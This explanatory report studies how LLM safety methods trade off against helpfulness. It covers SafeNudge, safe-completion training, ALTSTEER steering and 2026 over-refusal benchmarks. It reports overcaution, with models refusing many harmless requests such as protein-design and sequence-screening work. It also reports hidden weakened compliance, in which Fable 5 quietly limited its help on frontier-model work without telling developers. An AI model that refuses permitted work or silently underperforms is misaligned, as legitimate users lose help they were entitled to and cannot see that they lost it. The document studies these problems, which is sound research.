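Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich (2025) measured how a method called SafeNudge affects both safety and usefulness in *Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs*. After each new token, a small classifier uses the model's internal state to score the risk. If the score passes a threshold, the system inserts a hidden sentence saying that the answer was about to become unsafe and needs correcting. It then repeats the last few visible tokens so that the text reads smoothly, and the model continues.

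The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on 260 harmful requests and supplied the start of a harmful answer to each. They measured ordinary performance on 260 tasks from IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions. For comparison, they built a filter called c-FUDGE, which removes next tokens that the classifier flags as unsafe. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is, and a higher value usually means less fluent writing.

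| Method | Unsafe answers under attack | IFEval score | Perplexity under attack | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 55.4% | 0.61 | 5.4 | 1.00 |
| c-FUDGE | 45.4% | 0.56 | 20.2 | 3.07 |
| SafeNudge | 25.0% | 0.55 | 6.6 | 1.32 |

SafeNudge prevents more than half of the unsafe answers and lowers the IFEval score by about a tenth. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are attacks of this kind. SafeNudge would prevent about 30 unsafe answers and spoil about 594 ordinary tasks, so it is worthwhile only if an unsafe answer is at least roughly 20 times as bad as a failed task. For a version of Llama with its safety training removed, unsafe answers fell only from 82.7% to 72.3%, and the IFEval score fell from 0.60 to 0.56. At the same attack rate, an unsafe answer would have to be about 38 times as bad as a failed task.

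A different threshold might give a better result. Between thresholds of 0.2 and about 0.8, the classifier flagged most harmful answers and few ordinary ones. But Fonseca and colleagues report IFEval scores at only one setting. They also trained the classifier partly on answers to other IFEval tasks, so it might interrupt unfamiliar kinds of tasks more often.

### Between a refusal and a full answer

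SafeNudge rarely produces a plain refusal. In one example, the model had begun to write a website promoting conspiracy theories and instead produced one debunking them. A test that counts only refusals would miss both the safety gained and the usefulness lost in such an answer. At least three outcomes need separate counts:

- **Full refusal:** the user gets nothing of what they asked for.
- **Partial refusal:** the model declines part of the request and helps with the rest.
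- **Weak compliance:** the model appears to comply but gives little help.

Jain and colleagues separated the first two on XSTest, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Harmless, full refusal | Harmless, partial refusal | Unsafe, full refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No token | 17.2% | 4.4% | 89.0% |
| One refuse token | 16.4% | 4.4% | 90.5% |
| One refuse token, switched off | 5.6% | 3.2% | 63.5% |
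| Five refuse tokens | 12.0% | 1.6% | 88.5% |
| Five refuse tokens, switched off | 6.8% | 1.2% | 72.5% |

Switching off the single token led the model to answer 27 more harmless requests, but also 54 more unsafe ones. The apparent advantage of five tokens is partly a judging error, because the model sometimes refused by giving a reason unrelated to safety, and GPT-4 counted the response as compliance.

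Weak compliance is the hardest outcome for a user to notice. Users may rely on a quietly weakened answer when a refusal would have let them know to look for help elsewhere. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, pointed to a passage in the Fable 5 system card about measures Anthropic had added to limit the model's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, developers were not notified when this happened. Within two days of the launch, Anthropic had called it the "wrong tradeoff" and begun visibly handing these requests to Opus 4.8.

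A low helpfulness score indicates a loss only when the model could have given a more helpful answer safely. Si and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 0.03 to 0.04 out of 1 for helpfulness on two sets of harmful requests, which they attribute to blanket refusal. Those refusals lost nothing useful wherever the model could only have scored higher by helping with the crime.

### The case for safe partial answers

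Starting with GPT-5, OpenAI trained models to give partial answers. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues explain why in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), using two versions of a question that asked for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered the neutrally worded version in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. Its response depended on the apparent intent of the request, which a user can disguise, rather than on the danger of the answer.

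Safe-completion training gives the model three options: a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, or a refusal that suggests alternatives. During reinforcement learning, each response receives a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both from 0 to 1. The reward is:

r = h × s

An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by helping with the user's underlying goal in a safe way. Suppose a question about a dangerous chemical produces four possible answers:

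| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General overview with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Overview with one borderline detail | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

The overview wins, whereas training that rewards only correct refusals would favour the first answer.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. They trained two models that differed only in the kind of safety training. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored more than 1 point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. GPT-5 was also safer than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but those two models differ in many other ways.

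On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time.

The remaining unsafe answers were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

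There are several reasons for caution. The helpfulness scale gives a bare refusal 1 point and a refusal with safety advice 2, so part of the helpfulness gain on malicious prompts comes from more informative refusals. OpenAI also loosened its policy on illicit behaviour, so some general overviews it used to forbid now count as safe. The human reviewers never saw the policy, so their results are more convincing on this point. In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor.

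The reward formula also penalizes catastrophic answers too lightly, giving them 0 when a bare refusal gets 0.10. A detailed answer with a 70% chance of being completely safe and a 30% chance of being a severe violation has an expected reward of 0.7, which is higher than the 0.6 for the overview. By contrast, an operator who set H at 19B would refuse once the risk exceeded 5%. The formula alone therefore suits minor harms better than grave ones, for which a provider needs extra safeguards.

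### When the alternative leaks

Partial answers also create new chances to reveal something harmful. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, measured this with a method that needs no retraining. ALTSTEER adds two vectors to the model's internal state as it writes, one that pushes towards refusing and one that pushes towards explaining and offering alternatives. Their strengths at token i, out of a maximum of m, are:

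refusal strength = a(1 − √(i/m)), alternative strength = b(1 + √(i/m))

For Llama 3.1 8B, a is 1.5, b is 1 and m is 512. At token 128, the refusal strength has halved to 0.75 and the alternative strength has risen to 1.5, so the answer begins as a refusal and turns into advice. The system applies the vectors only if the request already moves the model's internal state towards refusing.

On four sets of harmful requests, ALTSTEER raised the share of responses with a safe alternative from 22.4% to 61.1%. It also raised the share of alternatives that contained unsafe material from 8.6% to 18.0%. Because there were also three times as many alternatives, the share of all responses with an unsafe alternative rose from about 2% to 13%. Steering only towards alternatives, without the initial push to refuse, made 24.9% of them unsafe. ALTSTEER did not improve Qwen2.5 7B, which already offered alternatives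 most of the time.

ALTSTEER had little effect on harmless requests. With it, Llama complied with 93.6% of XSTest's harmless questions and solved 74.3% of the GSM8K mathematics problems, compared with 74.6% without it. CAST, a rival method, reduced the GSM8K score to 0.4% because it triggered refusals on ordinary mathematics.

Models already give many of these partial answers to users who know how to ask. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, took 265 requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, that models sometimes refused. When Jordan rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic, the refusals disappeared in 263 cases. Safe completion gives a similar answer without the user having to rephrase the request.

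### How often do models over-refuse in 2026?

Recent models almost never refuse the older test questions. In August 2026, Jordan ran six models on several public test sets. The first three columns are for prompts labelled harmless, and the last is for harmful ones:

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, refused by the model | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 59.7% |
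| Claude Opus 5, blocked by a classifier | 1.2% | 17.4% | 13.0% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% |

XSTest scores no longer separate these models, but their refusal rates on FalseReject still range from 15% to 45%. The lower refusal rates on HarmBench do not prove that a model is less safe, because a safe partial answer does not count as a refusal. For the same reason, a falling refusal rate on harmless prompts does not prove that users get full answers.

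A separate classifier produced half of Opus 5's refusals across the test sets, before the model could write its own. On OR-Bench-Hard, the classifier produced 74%. Anthropic would have to change the classifier or its threshold to remove these refusals, because retraining the model would not eliminate them.

Biology shows much larger losses. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Each set asked for the same kind of work on a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, and one from a toxin or an especially dangerous organism. They gave all 141 requests to 19 models in May 2026. The last column subtracts the refusal rate for the harmless proteins from the rate for the most dangerous ones:

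| Model | Harmless proteins refused | Most dangerous refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 23.4 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100.0% | 66.7 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 13.2 points |

Opus 4.7 refused harmless work more than twice as often as Opus 4.6. The earlier version already refused 100% of the most dangerous group, so the stricter one gained nothing there. Kimi refused nearly everything, so its refusal rates barely differed between the groups.

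A large difference is not always desirable, however. The requests about dangerous proteins still had a legitimate research purpose, so some of those refusals were also a loss. Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 other requests that openly aimed at harm. Grok, Kimi, GPT-5.5 and all the Claude models refused every one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96%, even though it answered most of the research questions. A simple refusal rate would not show partial answers, which made up 15.8% of all responses in the study.

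Other tests also find the greatest losses in specialised subjects. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen biological sequences for hazards. Of 100 harmless sequences, Claude Sonnet 5 refused to screen 37 and Opus 4.8 refused 18, while the less capable Haiku 4.5 refused none. In programming, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more harmless ones.

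Fable 5 had the same uneven pattern at its launch in June 2026. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal on general subjects covered by its usage policy. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Artificial Analysis, which tests a wider range of work, found that it passed about 8% of tasks to Opus 4.8.

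Anthropic says that the safeguards on Fable 5.1 produce fewer false positives than those on Fable 5 did at launch, but still trigger more often than those on Opus 5. It chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at cyberattacks. In the cost formula, a more capable model raises H and lowers the threshold, so the classifier flags more harmless users unless it also improves.
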